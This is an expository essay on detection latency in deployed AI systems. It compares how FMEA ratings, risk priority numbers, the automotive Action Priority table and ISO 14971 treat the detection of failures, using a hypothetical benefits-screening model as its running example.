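# Detection latency as a dimension of risk for deployed AI systems

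## What detection latency means and where it sits in a risk estimate

Detection latency is the time between the moment a system begins to behave wrongly and the moment someone able to act on the problem learns of it. Engineers measure it for cars, power equipment and web services. It matters for artificial intelligence because a deployed model can go on producing answers, on time and in the right format, long after the answers have stopped being correct. (Engineers also use "latency" for the delay before a system responds. That is a different quantity.)

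### Four moments in one failure

In a hypothetical case, a benefits agency uses a model to screen 2,000 claims a week. When a large payroll company changes the layout of its payslips, the model starts to misread part-time earnings and reject about 40 valid claims a week. The servers stay up and the letters go out on time. After ten weeks, an appeals officer who keeps overturning similar rejections calls the team that runs the model. The engineers need a week to trace the errors to the payslips and two more to release a corrected version.

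| Moment | In the benefits case | Time since the previous moment |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | The model starts to misread payslips | |
| Detection | The appeals officer reaches the team that runs the model | 10 weeks (the detection latency) |
| Diagnosis | The engineers find the cause | 1 week |
| Repair | The corrected model goes live | 2 weeks |

If the model keeps running throughout, it wrongly rejects 520 claims, 400 of them before detection. The team can avoid the other 120 by switching the model off and handing the claims to caseworkers as soon as it knows something is wrong, even before it knows the cause.

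In *Know thy enemy*, a guide to ranking risks for Google Cloud's customers, Brown measures detection time from when a problem first manifests until it reaches "someone (or something) capable of remediating it". If a claimant phones the agency in week two and a clerk who cannot change the model logs the complaint, the problem still counts as undetected under this definition. The International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, Electropedia, defines *fault detection time* (2024) as the interval between a failure and the detection of the resulting fault, without specifying who must detect it. It has separate terms for the time to locate, diagnose and correct a fault. Brown's endpoint is better for a risk estimate because a complaint protects no one while it waits to reach someone who can act on it.

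Operators can detect a failure well before they can diagnose it. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) studied failures in a personal assistant built on language models. On two consecutive days, its evening digest failed with the message "502: Bad Gateway". Daytime jobs had used up a backup provider's free quota, but three layers of software had each removed part of that explanation, so the operator received an alert with no useful information. More often in Wu's records, the long delay came before detection. Silent failures took ten to a hundred times as long to detect as to repair. Wu collected only incidents that had a silent phase, all from one system, so this ratio does not apply to failures in general.

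Onset is when the failure starts, which can be later than when the fault was introduced. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, sets out the standard vocabulary. A fault is the cause of an error, an error is a wrong internal state, and a failure occurs when the service itself becomes incorrect. A fault that has not yet produced an error is dormant. The benefits model could never read the new payslips, so its fault was dormant from the day of release until the Monday when the first such payslip arrived and the decisions went wrong. That Monday is the onset. An operator can usually establish the date only by going back through old cases.

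### Silent failures

The agency had a silent failure, one that triggers no alert and is discovered through an audit, a complaint or chance. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a paper on resilience rules for financial firms, describes a similar failure in which a model scores every application on time and every availability metric is green, but its decisions fit a changed population less and less well. *FailureAtlas* (2026) also distinguishes silent failures in language-model services from loud ones, which set off the on-call alarm. The silent failures return the normal HTTP success code and pass every standard health check.

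The term "silent failure" can be confusing, because Avižienis and colleagues use it for a system that delivers no output at all. This is nearly the opposite of a failure without a warning signal, which they call "unsignaled".

Detection latency is how long people take to find a failure, while silence concerns how they find it. The two usually go together, and *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) puts them on one scale: "immediate" failures raise an alert within minutes, "delayed" ones are discovered within hours or days, and "silent" ones surface weeks or months later through audits, complaints or manual review. But a complaint can arrive within an hour, and an alert can sit unread for a month. Bajaj's list of operational failures includes alerts that reach the wrong team or no team. The scheme can still represent such cases because it also records the time to detection, in hours, as a separate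 field.

### Severity, occurrence and risk tiers

Most definitions of risk combine severity, which is how bad the consequences of a failure are if it runs its course, with occurrence, which is how often such a failure is likely to begin. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, computes an index for each hazard by multiplying its probability by its severity, with no separate term for detection. Some methods add one, notably failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which lists the ways a product can fail and also rates detectability, or how likely the existing checks are to reveal a given failure.

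A system's risk tier determines which safeguards it must have. The car industry's functional-safety standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), has four such tiers, from A, the least stringent, to D. Bajaj proposes four for AI. "Decision-critical" uses, such as credit decisions, may have at most one severity-weighted failure per 1,000 requests, while experimental prototypes may have up to 100. Bajaj treats detectability as a basic attribute of every incident but assigns a system's tier by its use alone.

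Where would latency go in such an estimate? Brown puts it inside the impact of a failure:

*expected annual loss = (time to detect + time to repair) × (365.25 ÷ days between failures) × share of users affected*

In the benefits case, detection takes 70 days, and diagnosis and repair take another 21. If a failure like this begins every two years and affects 2% of claimants, the expected loss is 91 × 0.5 × 0.02, equivalent to about 0.9 days of total outage a year. The 70 days before detection account for 77% of that loss. If the agency had detected the failure after one week, the loss would have been under 0.3 days a year.

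Brown's formula comes from web services, where each minute of downtime costs about as much as the next. The harm from wrongly refused benefits may not grow so evenly, since a family can cover one missed payment more easily than five. Still, the formula shows that latency may already be part of severity rather than a third factor beside severity and occurrence. Avižienis and colleagues suggest rating severity by the length of an outage where availability is at stake, and by the possibility of danger to human life where safety is. So time counts towards severity in some ratings and not in others. Two careful assessors could give the benefits model different severity scores simply because one pictured a week of wrong decisions and the other a year.

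### How a chance becomes a length of time

The frequency of checks connects detectability, which is a probability or a rating that stands for one, to latency, which is a length of time measured in hours or weeks.

If each check has a chance *p* of revealing a failure, independently of earlier checks, the chance that check *k* is the first to reveal it is (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*−1</sup> × *p*, and the average number of checks needed is 1/*p*. This is a standard result in statistical process control, which uses charts to spot when a process has changed. *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC* writes the average as 1/(1 − β), where β is the chance that a single data point gives no signal even though something has changed.

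Suppose the agency's only routine check is a reviewer who re-reads five random decisions a week and recognises a wrong rejection on sight. If 2% of decisions are wrong, the chance of finding at least one in a week is 1 − 0.98<sup>5</sup>, or just under 10%. The average wait is a little over ten weeks, but about 36% of such failures would still be undiscovered after ten weeks, and 13% after twenty. Re-reading fifty decisions a week would raise the weekly chance to 64% and cut the average wait to about a week and a half.

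A problem can be highly detectable and still take a long time to detect if checks are infrequent. A quarterly audit that catches a problem half the time needs two audits on average, or about six months. A crude daily check that catches it one time in ten needs about ten days on average. An assessor who ranked the two safeguards by their chance of success per check would put the slower one first. However, frequent checking also produces more false alarms. A check with a 1% chance of signalling when nothing is wrong does so about every hundred days if it runs daily, and about every two years if it runs weekly.

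The calculation also assumes that every check has some chance of detecting the failure. Bajaj considers failures for which that chance is zero because every measurement in use gives the same reading as it would for a healthy system. Repeating those measurements doesn't help, so the expected time to detection is infinite unless someone adds a new monitor, a person reviews the outputs directly, or the harm becomes visible in some other way.

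### Why one model can have two latencies

Bajaj calls a failure detectable if at least one of the monitors an operator has deployed gives an abnormal reading, and undetectable otherwise. The operator's blindness to a failure is "incidental" if it exists only because nobody installed the right monitor, and "structural" if no function of the available signals could reveal the failure. The agency's blindness was incidental, because a weekly chart of rejection rates by payroll company would have shown a jump.

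A second agency might use the same model but have a caseworker read every rejection before the letter goes out. When the payslips change on the same Monday, the model makes the same mistakes, but the caseworkers probably notice within days. Wu describes latency as a measure of "observational distance", meaning that a failure lasts longer the further it is from anyone or anything in a position to observe it.

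Practitioners run into this dependence whenever they try to standardise monitoring. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports views gathered at three workshops held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. One of the main barriers it lists is that monitoring is specific to each use. Another barrier is the lack of correct answers to compare a model's output with. After deployment, these answers often come late, cost a lot or never arrive. In the benefits case, the agency learns that a rejection was wrong only if the claimant appeals, so detection latency depends partly on how many claimants know they can appeal.

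Khlaaf argues that a general-purpose model needs a separate risk assessment for each intended use. Aviation authorities likewise certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no standard assessment for a "generic" vehicle. Detection latency depends on the combination of failure, monitors and setting, so a figure for "the model's detection latency" would mean very little. Any risk tier that counted latency would therefore apply to a deployment, and could change when the operator added or removed a monitor, even if the model stayed the same.

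### Faults that wait for a second event

The payslip failure does harm from its first day, but other faults are harmless until something else goes wrong. In car safety, these are called latent faults. The chipmaker Microchip's glossary defines a latent fault as one that does not make operation unsafe by itself and that neither a safety mechanism nor the driver notices within a set interval. A typical example is a failed detection circuit. Microchip contrasts latent faults with single-point faults, which no safety mechanism covers and which lead directly to a breach of a safety goal. General usage is broader, and Electropedia's *latent fault* (2024) covers any fault that has not become apparent, whether or not it is already doing damage. The narrower automotive sense is more useful for thinking about delay.

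AI systems have latent faults of this kind. In the assistant that Wu studied, a monitoring script crashed and stayed down for seven days because nothing was checking it. In the same system, 67 automated checks that contained no code ran for months and passed every time. Both faults removed a protection that the operator believed was in place, but neither produced a wrong answer for the user.

The benefits agency would have a latent fault if its reviewer left and nobody took over the weekly re-reading. The loss would harm no claimants until the payslips changed, when a failure that the reviewer might have caught could continue until somebody appealed. Each further week of delay in detecting the payslip failure adds about 40 wrongly refused claims, whereas each week without a reviewer adds another chance that a new failure will begin while nobody is checking.

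### Whether a tier should count the time

There are three main positions on whether the tiers that sort deployed AI systems by risk should count detection latency alongside severity. The first is to score detectability together with severity and occurrence, as FMEA does. The second is to leave it out of the score, so that severity and occurrence alone decide the tier. The third is to keep the score as it is and limit undetected time by a separate rule, much as car makers work to a "fault tolerant time interval". *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) describes this interval as the time limit within which a vehicle's safety mechanisms must detect a dangerous fault and react to it.

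## The case for scoring detectability alongside severity

Suppose two failures are equally severe and begin equally often, but one operator learns of the problem within an hour and the other after a year. A score based only on severity and occurrence would be the same for both. At the benefits agency, where the model wrongly refuses about 40 claims a week, an hour's delay would mean about one wrong refusal and a year's delay about 2,080.

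The tie comes from how some risk methods define severity. The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) has analysts consider the worst consequence a failure could ultimately have. If nobody ever noticed the misread payslips, the outcome would be just as bad at an agency that checks its decisions as at one that doesn't, so both get the same severity. A detectability score would reflect how likely the failure is to reach that worst outcome, which the severity rating leaves out.

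Analysts often estimate occurrence from past failures, but the records contain only the ones somebody noticed. Pandey and Singh (2026), in *Failure Atlas*, describe a survivorship bias in bug trackers and incident reviews, in which failures that set off alarms fill the records because monitoring exists to catch them. If they are right, a score without detectability understates the risk of silent failures because it leaves out how long they last and relies on an undercount of how often they occur.

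Scoring detectability also has a practical advantage. The agency can't make a refused payment matter less to a family or stop payroll companies from redesigning their payslips, but it can start a weekly chart of rejection rates. If the chart lowers the system's risk score, the agency has a reason to build it.

### How FMEA scores detection

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is the main precedent for this view, though it did not start out with a detection score. The engineers' association IEEE, in *Failure Mode Effect & Criticality Analysis (FMECA)*, traces the method to a US military procedure of 1949, which the Department of Defense revised in 1980. It later spread to civil aviation and nuclear power. The 1980 standard ranks failures by severity and probability only. It defines a "detection mechanism", the means by which an operator or maintenance crew can discover a failure, and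 has analysts work out how crews would detect each one, but the answer doesn't change the ranking. (The standard also excludes software.)

The car industry's version includes a numerical rating for detection. A team picks one function of a product and writes down a way it could fail, the effects and possible causes of that failure, and the checks already in place. It then gives three ratings from 1 to 10, where a higher number is always worse. Quality-One's *Severity, Occurrence, and Detection Criteria for Design FMEA* (2002), a reference guide for car engineers, defines them as follows.

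| Rating | Severity | Occurrence | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Affects safe operation or breaks regulations, without warning | At least 100 failures per 1,000 vehicles | The checks will not or cannot reveal the fault, or there are no checks |
| 5 | Comfort features work less well than they should | 2 per 1,000 | Moderate chance that the checks reveal it |
| 1 | No discernible effect | At most 0.01 per 1,000 | The checks will almost certainly reveal it |

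The product of the three ratings is the risk priority number (RPN):

*RPN = severity × occurrence × detection*

The risk priority number (RPN) runs from 1 to 1,000. The guide's example is the risk that a team does its FMEA badly. The team rates severity 10, occurrence 5 and detection 2, which gives an RPN of 100. It then brings in an expert facilitator, which cuts occurrence to 2 and the RPN to 40. If the team had rated detection 10 because nobody would notice a bad analysis, the starting RPN would have been 500.

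That fivefold gap is the intended effect of scoring detectability. Of two failures with the same severity and occurrence, the one that is harder to catch ranks higher. The guide still prefers prevention to better detection. It advises teams to eliminate the most severe failure modes and reduce occurrence first, and calls improved testing the "last option". Its severity scale also reflects detectability slightly, because a safety failure that gives a warning rates 9 instead of 10.

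Bauer (1999), in *Objective Detection Ranking Guidelines for Performing Process Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, called the car industry's then-current criteria for assigning the detection number "very subjective" and easy to use to skew the RPN. A team could lower its RPN by rating its own inspections more favorably. Bauer's replacement criteria rest on facts that a second assessor can verify, such as whether an inspection is manual or automated, whether it finds the cause or only the resulting failure, and how far from the source it happens. For an AI system, a comparable criterion might be whether a monitor examines the model's decisions or only the server that delivers them.

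### Why the classic rating does not measure time in use

The classic detection rating is an estimate of whether the maker will catch a defect before the product ships. *New global FMEA standard* (2018), a presentation of a draft handbook by VDA QMC, the German car industry's quality centre, limits the design rating to checks made before the design goes to production and the manufacturing rating to checks made before the product ships.

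These scales do account for time, but only time on the development schedule. In the draft, a well-proven test that engineers run before the technical release of the design can earn a 3 or 4, while a procedure of uncertain value run after the release, just before production starts, gets a 7 or 8. Early detection matters because it leaves room to change the design cheaply. The rating doesn't measure how long a defect would go unnoticed after reaching a customer.

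A fault that no factory test can find gets a detectability rating of 10, even if it would set off a warning light within a second of occurring on the road. A slow leak that factory tests reliably catch gets a low rating, although a driver might not notice one for years.

The payslip failure would rate a 10 at both benefits agencies, because the new layout didn't exist when the model went live and no test before release could have included it. Yet the second agency would probably notice the failure within days, because a caseworker there reads every rejection before the letter goes out. The classic rating doesn't reflect this difference in detection latency.

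Some engineers have adapted the scale for products in use. Accendo Reliability's *Example of In-service Detection Scale* (2018) ranks a failure by the kind of check that would reveal it:

| Rating | How the failure comes to light in service |
|---|---|
| 10 | It does not |
| 8–9 | Unplanned testing or inspection with the product offline |
| 6–7 | Planned periodic testing or monitoring, offline |
| 4–5 | Planned periodic testing or monitoring, online |
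| 1–3 | Automatic, continuous testing or monitoring, online |

If a band has two ratings, the worse one applies to a check that would "possibly" reveal the failure and the better one to a check that "most likely" would.

This is closer to latency, since continuous checks usually find things sooner than occasional ones, but it still isn't a length of time, because "periodic" can mean every hour or every year. At the first benefits agency, a reviewer who re-reads five decisions a week might catch the payslip failure, which suggests a 5. A reviewer who re-reads fifty a week would most likely catch it, which suggests a 4. With severity and occurrence unchanged, the RPN falls by only a fifth, but the average wait before detection falls by about 85%.

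### Monitoring and system response

In 2019 the car industry added a form of FMEA for failures during use, called the supplemental FMEA for monitoring and system response (FMEA-MSR). It appeared in a joint handbook by the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG) in the United States and the VDA in Germany, which also replaced the RPN, whose arithmetic had many critics, with a lookup table. Before then, suppliers to both German and North American car makers had to rate the same failures on two different sets of tables. VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023) gives the resulting confusion as a reason for the handbook. SAE International's *Potential Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)* (2021), a widely used engineering standard, has since adopted FMEA-MSR.

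FMEA-MSR keeps the three-part structure but applies every rating to the vehicle in operation, as the software maker ReliaSoft explains in *Supplemental FMEA for Monitoring and System Response (FMEA-MSR)*. Frequency replaces occurrence and measures how often the cause arises. Monitoring replaces detection and measures how likely the vehicle or driver is to notice the fault. Severity now measures how serious the remaining harm is after the system has responded.

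The monitoring rating depends on a deadline called the fault tolerant time interval. In its corrections to the handbook, AIAG (2020) defines this as the minimum time a system can misbehave before a hazardous event occurs, assuming no safety mechanism steps in. The first printing called it a maximum. Under the corrected definition, if a fault might cause a crash after one to ten seconds, depending on the car's speed, the deadline is one second.

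To choose a rating, analysts need to compare how long the monitor and the response take together with how long the fault can last before it becomes dangerous. If monitoring and response take longer than that, monitoring rates a 10, the same as having no monitor. In the 2018 draft, a 7 means a low probability of detecting the fault or responding to it in time, and a 3 means a high probability that the system will detect it automatically and respond in time. A 1 means that it always will, in any operating condition.

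*Supplemental FMEA for Monitoring and System Response of Electronic Power Steering* (2022), by Chiyedu Rajasimha, Arjun and Gowdra Chandrashekhar, applies the method to a system with a short deadline. As an invented example, suppose a faulty sensor could make the motor pull the wheel dangerously after 100 milliseconds. A monitor that compares two sensors takes 20 milliseconds to detect the disagreement and another 30 to switch the motor off. The total of 50 milliseconds meets the deadline, so the driver has heavy steering instead of a crash. On the draft's severity scale, the effect drops from 10 (unsafe) to 7 (an essential function works less well). If the monitor took 150 milliseconds, the monitor itself would be rated 10 and the severity would stay at 10.

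FMEA-MSR counts the time to detection, but only as a pass or a fail. Because the motor takes 30 milliseconds to switch off, detection after 10 milliseconds is no better here than detection after 60, and detection after 90 is as bad as no detection at all. Pass-or-fail scoring suits hazards that arrive all at once, but it suits the benefits agency less well. If rejection letters go out two days after each decision, a weekly review will usually miss the deadline whether it covers five decisions or fifty. Both reviews would rate near the bad end of the scale, although the larger one would spare about 350 claimants a wrong refusal each time a failure like this occurred.

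The deadline is also hard to set. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* notes that car engineers can record exactly when a fault occurs but rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazardous event begins. AI operators often don't know either time. For example, a benefits claimant could be said to be harmed when the letter arrives, when the first payment fails to appear, or when the rent falls due.

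Anyone who borrowed the method for AI would also need to change its scope. According to Quality Training Portal's *AIAG-VDA FMEA-MSRs*, a design without monitoring and response components doesn't need this analysis. That exemption is reasonable for a car part that already has an ordinary FMEA, but if applied to AI systems it would leave out the deployments most likely to fail unnoticed.

### Loud and silent failures in AI services

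Pandey and Singh make the boldest claim for detectability in AI, that it almost entirely determines how severe a failure is. They study gateways, the software that routes an application's requests among several model providers. They classify each failure by the software layer where it starts and by whether it is loud or silent. They considered adding severity but dropped it as redundant, reasoning that loud failures get fixed because an alarm brings in engineers, while silent ones persist and do damage.

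Pandey and Singh's best evidence is a fault they found in their own test software. With five conversations running at once, the system kept track of context almost perfectly. With 100, it did so in about 28% of cases, because conversations were overwriting one another's history. Every request still returned a success code, and they noticed the fault only because they happened to be measuring whether the model stayed consistent from one turn to the next. In a second silent failure, which a developer reported publicly, a gateway merged the instructions for separate tools into one unusable string. The error appeared a turn later and directed debugging towards the network, where nothing was wrong.

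These cases show that a serious failure can pass every standard health check, and the mechanism is clear enough for others to reproduce, but they don't show that detectability determines severity. The catalogue lists three loud failures and two silent ones, and reports no severity measurement or time to detection for any of them. Some of the loud failures were also severe. One locked customers out of a gateway until somebody reset a counter by hand. In another, 100 software agents retried a failed request at the same time, overwhelmed the service and ran up charges for answers that nobody used.

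The sample is also too small to support Pandey and Singh's claim that no layer is exclusively loud or exclusively silent. In their grid, each of the four layers with entries has only loud or only silent failures. The fifth layer, the behaviour of the model itself, is empty because they found no report that met their standard of evidence. The payslip failure would belong there, as would most cases in which a model's judgement gets worse. Their survivorship argument may well explain why the row is empty, but it doesn't provide evidence about failures in that layer.

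Taken literally, the claim that detectability determines severity would also undercut the case for a separate detectability score, because rating both would count the same thing twice. The case depends on the two varying independently, and the severe but easily detected failures in the catalogue suggest that they do.

### Failures that weaken their own detection

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) give another reason to think that detectability changes over time. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, they argue that the most neglected AI failures "degrade correction", meaning that they weaken the people and procedures that would have caught them. One example is what they call calibration debt, in which users repeatedly see a system get things right and come to rely on it more than its accuracy warrants. Another is "fictional human oversight", in which a reviewer signs off on decisions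 without the time, evidence or authority to challenge them.

After a year of mostly correct rejections, caseworkers at the second benefits agency might skim the letters they once read closely. The model and the official procedure would be unchanged, but a new failure could last for months instead of days. A detection rating from launch day would be badly out of date, and one based on untested "human review" would have been too favorable from the start.

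Kasneci and Kasneci support parts of this with earlier research, including studies in which users often accepted incorrect AI recommendations. They only assert the larger claim that many of the most consequential failures in deployed systems are of this quiet kind. Their paper is a perspective piece with no new data, and they say they have not estimated how common such failures are. Their table of suggested indicators includes "mean time to detection and recovery" but gives no method for measuring it and no target value. They sort an AI system's actions into low, medium and high risk, with stricter approval at each level, but they don't include detectability in that sorting.

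Their most useful suggestion for a detectability score is fault injection, which means planting controlled faults in a realistic workflow to see whether the organisation detects, contains and recovers from them. The benefits agency could add 20 known wrong rejections to its caseworkers' files. If they caught 14, and the first took three days to reach the engineers, the agency would have a measured detection rate of 70% and a first figure for latency. It could repeat the exercise every few months to see whether attention was slipping. That would answer much of Bauer's complaint about subjective ratings, but it would mean extra work for the reviewers. It would also cover only the kinds of fault that somebody had thought to plant, which might not have included a new payslip layout before the payslips changed.

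## The case for leaving detectability out of the risk score

Planting known faults would make a detection rating more accurate, but it wouldn't settle whether the rating belongs in a risk score. Critics of FMEA object to multiplying detection by severity and occurrence. Medical-device makers use a definition of risk with only two parts, and detection already affects one of them. A score lowered because of a safeguard may also be too low once somebody switches that safeguard off.

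### The trouble with multiplying ranks

*Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022) compares two failures to show how the risk priority number (RPN) can hide a threat to life. The first endangers life (severity 10), happens fairly often (occurrence 6) and rarely escapes the checks (detection 2), so its RPN is 10 × 6 × 2, or 120. The second is a flaw that customers hardly notice (severity 2), but it happens just as often and no check could find it (detection 10), so its RPN is also 120.

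Such ties arise because the ratings are ranks. A 6 means only "worse than a 5 and not as bad as a 7". Wheeler explains in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* (2011) that adding numbers makes sense only if the steps between them are equal, and that multiplying them also requires a true zero. FMEA ratings have neither equal steps nor a true zero. On Quality-One's scale for car engineers, an occurrence rating of 5 means 2 failures per 1,000 vehicles, and a 10 means at least 100. Going from 5 to 10 therefore means at least fifty times as many failures, but it only doubles the RPN.

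The resulting scale has large gaps, such as the one between the highest possible score, 1,000, and the next highest, 900. The three ratings can combine in 1,000 ways, but Wheeler counts only 120 different products, and as many as 24 combinations give the same product. Bowles, in *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization in a Failure Modes Effects and Criticality Analysis* (2005), also criticises the RPN's uneven sensitivity to small changes. For example, raising detection by one point adds 100 to the score when severity and occurrence are both 10, but only 4 when they are both 2.

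These criticisms are correct, and they show that the RPN is a poor basis for risk tiers. But they apply to multiplying any ranks, with or without detection. Some organisations drop detection and multiply severity by occurrence, which has the same fault, because a failure with severity 10 and occurrence 1 gets the same score as one with severity 2 and occurrence 5.

The criticisms also do not apply to detection latency measured in hours, because twenty hours is twice as long as ten and zero hours means no delay. Brown's formula for expected loss can therefore multiply the length of a failure by its frequency without breaking Wheeler's rules.

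Wheeler also keeps detectability. For teams that insist on a ranking, he suggests rating each factor from 1 to 5 and writing the ratings as a three-digit code, with severity first, occurrence second and detectability last. Detectability then matters only when two failures have the same severity and occurrence. The code avoids invalid arithmetic on the ratings, but it is rigid, because any difference in severity outweighs the other two factors. A deadly failure that almost never happens and almost never escapes the checks (511) ranks above a slightly less serious one that happens constantly and that no check can find (455).

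Franceschini and Galetto (2001), in *A new approach for evaluation of risk priorities of failure modes*, let the design team decide how much each factor matters and then compare ranks without multiplying them. In their example of a cooling fan, motor burnout had the third-highest of four RPNs but came first when the team gave detection the most importance. But if the team gives all three factors the highest importance, a failure's priority is its lowest rating, so a deadly, frequent failure that tests almost always catch would fall to the bottom of the list.

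### The Action Priority table

The lookup table in the car industry's 2019 handbook assigns each failure an "Action Priority" of High, Medium or Low, giving the most weight to severity, less to occurrence and the least to detection. A team must act on a High or record why its current measures are enough. Barsalou's life-threatening failure gets a High, and the barely noticeable flaw gets a Low.

For failures with a severity of 9 or 10, the table works like this:

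| Occurrence | Detection 1 | Detection 2–4 | Detection 5–6 | Detection 7–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–10 | High | High | High | High |
| 4–5 | Medium | High | High | High |
| 2–3 | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| 1 | Low | Low | Low | Low |

In the table's top row, better detection does not change the priority. Levinson describes a less severe case with the same result in Quality Digest. Workers sometimes misaligned a metal part before drilling it, a failure he rates 7 for severity and 8 for occurrence. An electrical contact then stopped the drill whenever the part was out of place, which improved the detection rating from 8 to 2 and eliminated the mounting errors. The priority stayed High because workers still had to reposition parts. The table therefore encourages teams to prevent the cause even when they already catch every instance of it.

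Detection has the least weight of any factor overall, but it matters much more for failures that are severe and rare. At an occurrence rating of 2 or 3, it can move the priority of a severe failure from Low to High. Many of the AI failures that people worry about most would fall in this category, if anyone could estimate how often they begin.

Barsalou compared the two methods on 10,000 simulated sets of ratings. About 250 sets had a High priority but an RPN below 100, a common threshold for action, while 625 had a Low priority but an RPN of 100 or more. The simulation spread the ratings evenly, so these figures don't show how often the methods would disagree in a real factory. Barsalou also points out that the table ranks what to do next, not how large a risk is. Assigning AI systems to tiers would be a new use for it.

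### Counting a safeguard twice

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, defines risk as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. As van Vroonhoven, who convenes the working group behind the standard, explains in *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*, a manufacturer can split the probability into two parts:

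*probability of harm = P1 × P2*

P1 is the chance that a hazardous situation arises, and P2 is the chance that the situation then leads to harm. Van Vroonhoven lists alarms among the protective measures that can lower the probability of harm. An alarm that lets somebody step in before a patient is hurt lowers P2.

Suppose an infusion pump delivers too much of a drug once in every 10,000 treatments, and every uncorrected overdose injures the patient. If an alarm brings a nurse in time to prevent nine out of ten of these injuries, the chance of injury falls to 1 in 100,000. If the manufacturer then multiplies this probability by a detection rating, which the alarm has improved from 10 to 2, the risk score falls fiftyfold even though injuries fall only tenfold.

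The double counting occurs only if the score uses the probability of harm, which already takes detection into account. FMEA's occurrence rating measures how often a failure or its cause arises, before any check can catch it. ISO/TR 24971, ISO's guidance on the standard, also distinguishes the probability of a fault from the probability of harm (ISO, 2020). A score based on severity and the frequency of faults therefore leaves detection out.

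The benefits agency handles about 208,000 claims in two years. If one payslip failure begins in that time and lasts ten weeks before someone switches the model off, 400 claimants, or about 1 in 520, are wrongly refused. If it lasts one week, 40 claimants are wrongly refused, or about 1 in 5,200. An assessor who estimates the chance of harm per claim therefore accounts for the delay without a third factor, but one who records only "one failure every two years" will give both cases the same score.

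ISO/TR 24971 divides risk estimation into probability and severity, with no separate heading for detection. It does have a heading for risks whose probability nobody can estimate, and it allows manufacturers to judge the acceptability of these by severity alone. CEN's *Medical devices* (2026), the final draft of a supplement on machine learning, notes that some machine-learning risks may be of this kind. This weakens the case for a two-part score, because if detection counts only by lowering the probability of harm, it doesn't count when the assessor can't estimate that probability.

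The draft partly makes up for this later, when manufacturers weigh a device's overall remaining risk against its benefits. Under the draft, they should include situations in which the device could fail "silently", because such failures can go undetected. It gives no formula for this, so manufacturers would use their judgement.

Other health-related risk methods do rate detection separately. *Safety Risk Management for Medical Devices* (Elahi, 2022) includes a software FMEA template that grades how critical a failure is by severity and detectability, without occurrence. A failure of medium severity goes from the lowest grade to the highest as detectability worsens. Elahi has contributed to ISO 14971, so at least one specialist in the two-part definition sees a use for detection ratings, though in analyzing faults rather than in the final risk estimate. According to *The Failure Space of Clinical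 Trials*, an international guideline requires clinical trial sponsors to evaluate risks by likelihood, detectability and impact.

### Safeguards that disappear

A rule can undermine itself if the safeguards it requires in a high tier also qualify an agency for a lower one. Suppose a regulator requires caseworkers to read every rejection at high-tier agencies, but lets agencies with good detection move down. The second benefits agency, whose caseworkers already read every rejection, would qualify for the lower tier. That tier wouldn't require the reviews, so the agency could reassign the caseworkers to save money. It would then keep its low-tier label until the next assessment, with almost no means of noticing a payslip failure.

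A score based only on severity and how often failures begin avoids this problem. It allows for detection failing, and the caseworkers stay in place for as long as the model can wrongly refuse benefits.

Yet ignoring safeguards can make a score unrealistic. Van Vroonhoven discourages manufacturers from estimating a device's risk as if it lacked a protective measure that is always part of its design. An alarm wired into every pump, for example, belongs in the estimate because no hospital will use the pump without it. By the same reasoning, a tier could give credit for a check built into an AI system that the operator can't turn off, but not for a caseworker whom a manager can reassign. Most monitoring of deployed AI is closer to the caseworker, because the operator can remove it.

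Preventive measures can also fail or be removed. An agency might reduce the occurrence of payslip failures by sending any unfamiliar layout to a person, then drop that rule during a busy month. Applied strictly, the objection would therefore exclude occurrence too, leaving only severity in the score.

Still, detection warrants more caution than prevention because its failures are harder to notice. If a preventive measure stops working, failures become more frequent, and a working monitor may show the increase. If the monitor stops working, it raises no alerts, just as when there are no problems to report. This happened with the dead monitoring script in Wu's assistant. Any risk tier that gives credit for detection should therefore require regular proof that the detection still works, and the credit should end when that proof expires.

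### Ratings that suit the rater

An operator can manipulate its detection score instead of improving detection. Barsalou notes that better checks don't change how bad a failure's effects would be, so a team that wants a lower total usually has to lower its occurrence or detection rating. Making failures rarer or easier to detect takes work, but a team may be able to lower its detection rating just by being optimistic about its own inspections, as Bauer complained in 1999.

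Drug regulators have faced the same problem. When ICH, the body that harmonises rules for medicines, revised its guideline on quality risk management, it added a section on managing and minimising subjectivity (ICH, 2023). The guideline states that subjectivity "cannot be completely eliminated", according to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals.

The 2019 car handbook leaves less room for optimistic detection ratings by tying them to the type of check. In its version for manufacturing processes, Levinson reports, human inspection can't earn a detection rating better than 6, however diligent the inspectors are. In the Action Priority table, a severe failure with an occurrence rating of 2 or 3 and a detection rating of 6 gets a Medium, even if the team promises careful inspection. To reach Low, the team needs a better automated check or a way to make the failure rarer.

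Outsiders can verify such criteria, but they describe the kind of check rather than its results. An automated monitor with a badly chosen threshold could get a better rating than a caseworker who catches nearly everything. Severity and occurrence ratings are also open to dispute. Subjectivity is a reason to ask for evidence behind a detection rating, but it is a good reason to exclude detection only if that evidence is much harder to get than evidence for the other two ratings.

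### Carrying hardware methods over to AI

Khlaaf argues, more fundamentally, that FMEA may be the wrong tool for AI. Engineers developed it for hardware parts that fail at random, for instance from wear or radiation, and at measurable rates. Software fails systematically, meaning that a design flaw produces the same failure whenever the same conditions arise. Khlaaf adds that FMEA examines defects in components, while many harms from machine-learning models emerge from the behaviour of the whole system.

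The payslip failure fits this description. Nothing in the model wore out. If fifty agencies had used it, it would have started misreading the new payslips at all fifty as soon as they arrived. A rate such as "2 failures per 1,000 units" would have been meaningless, because the number of failures depended on one payroll company's decision to change its layout.

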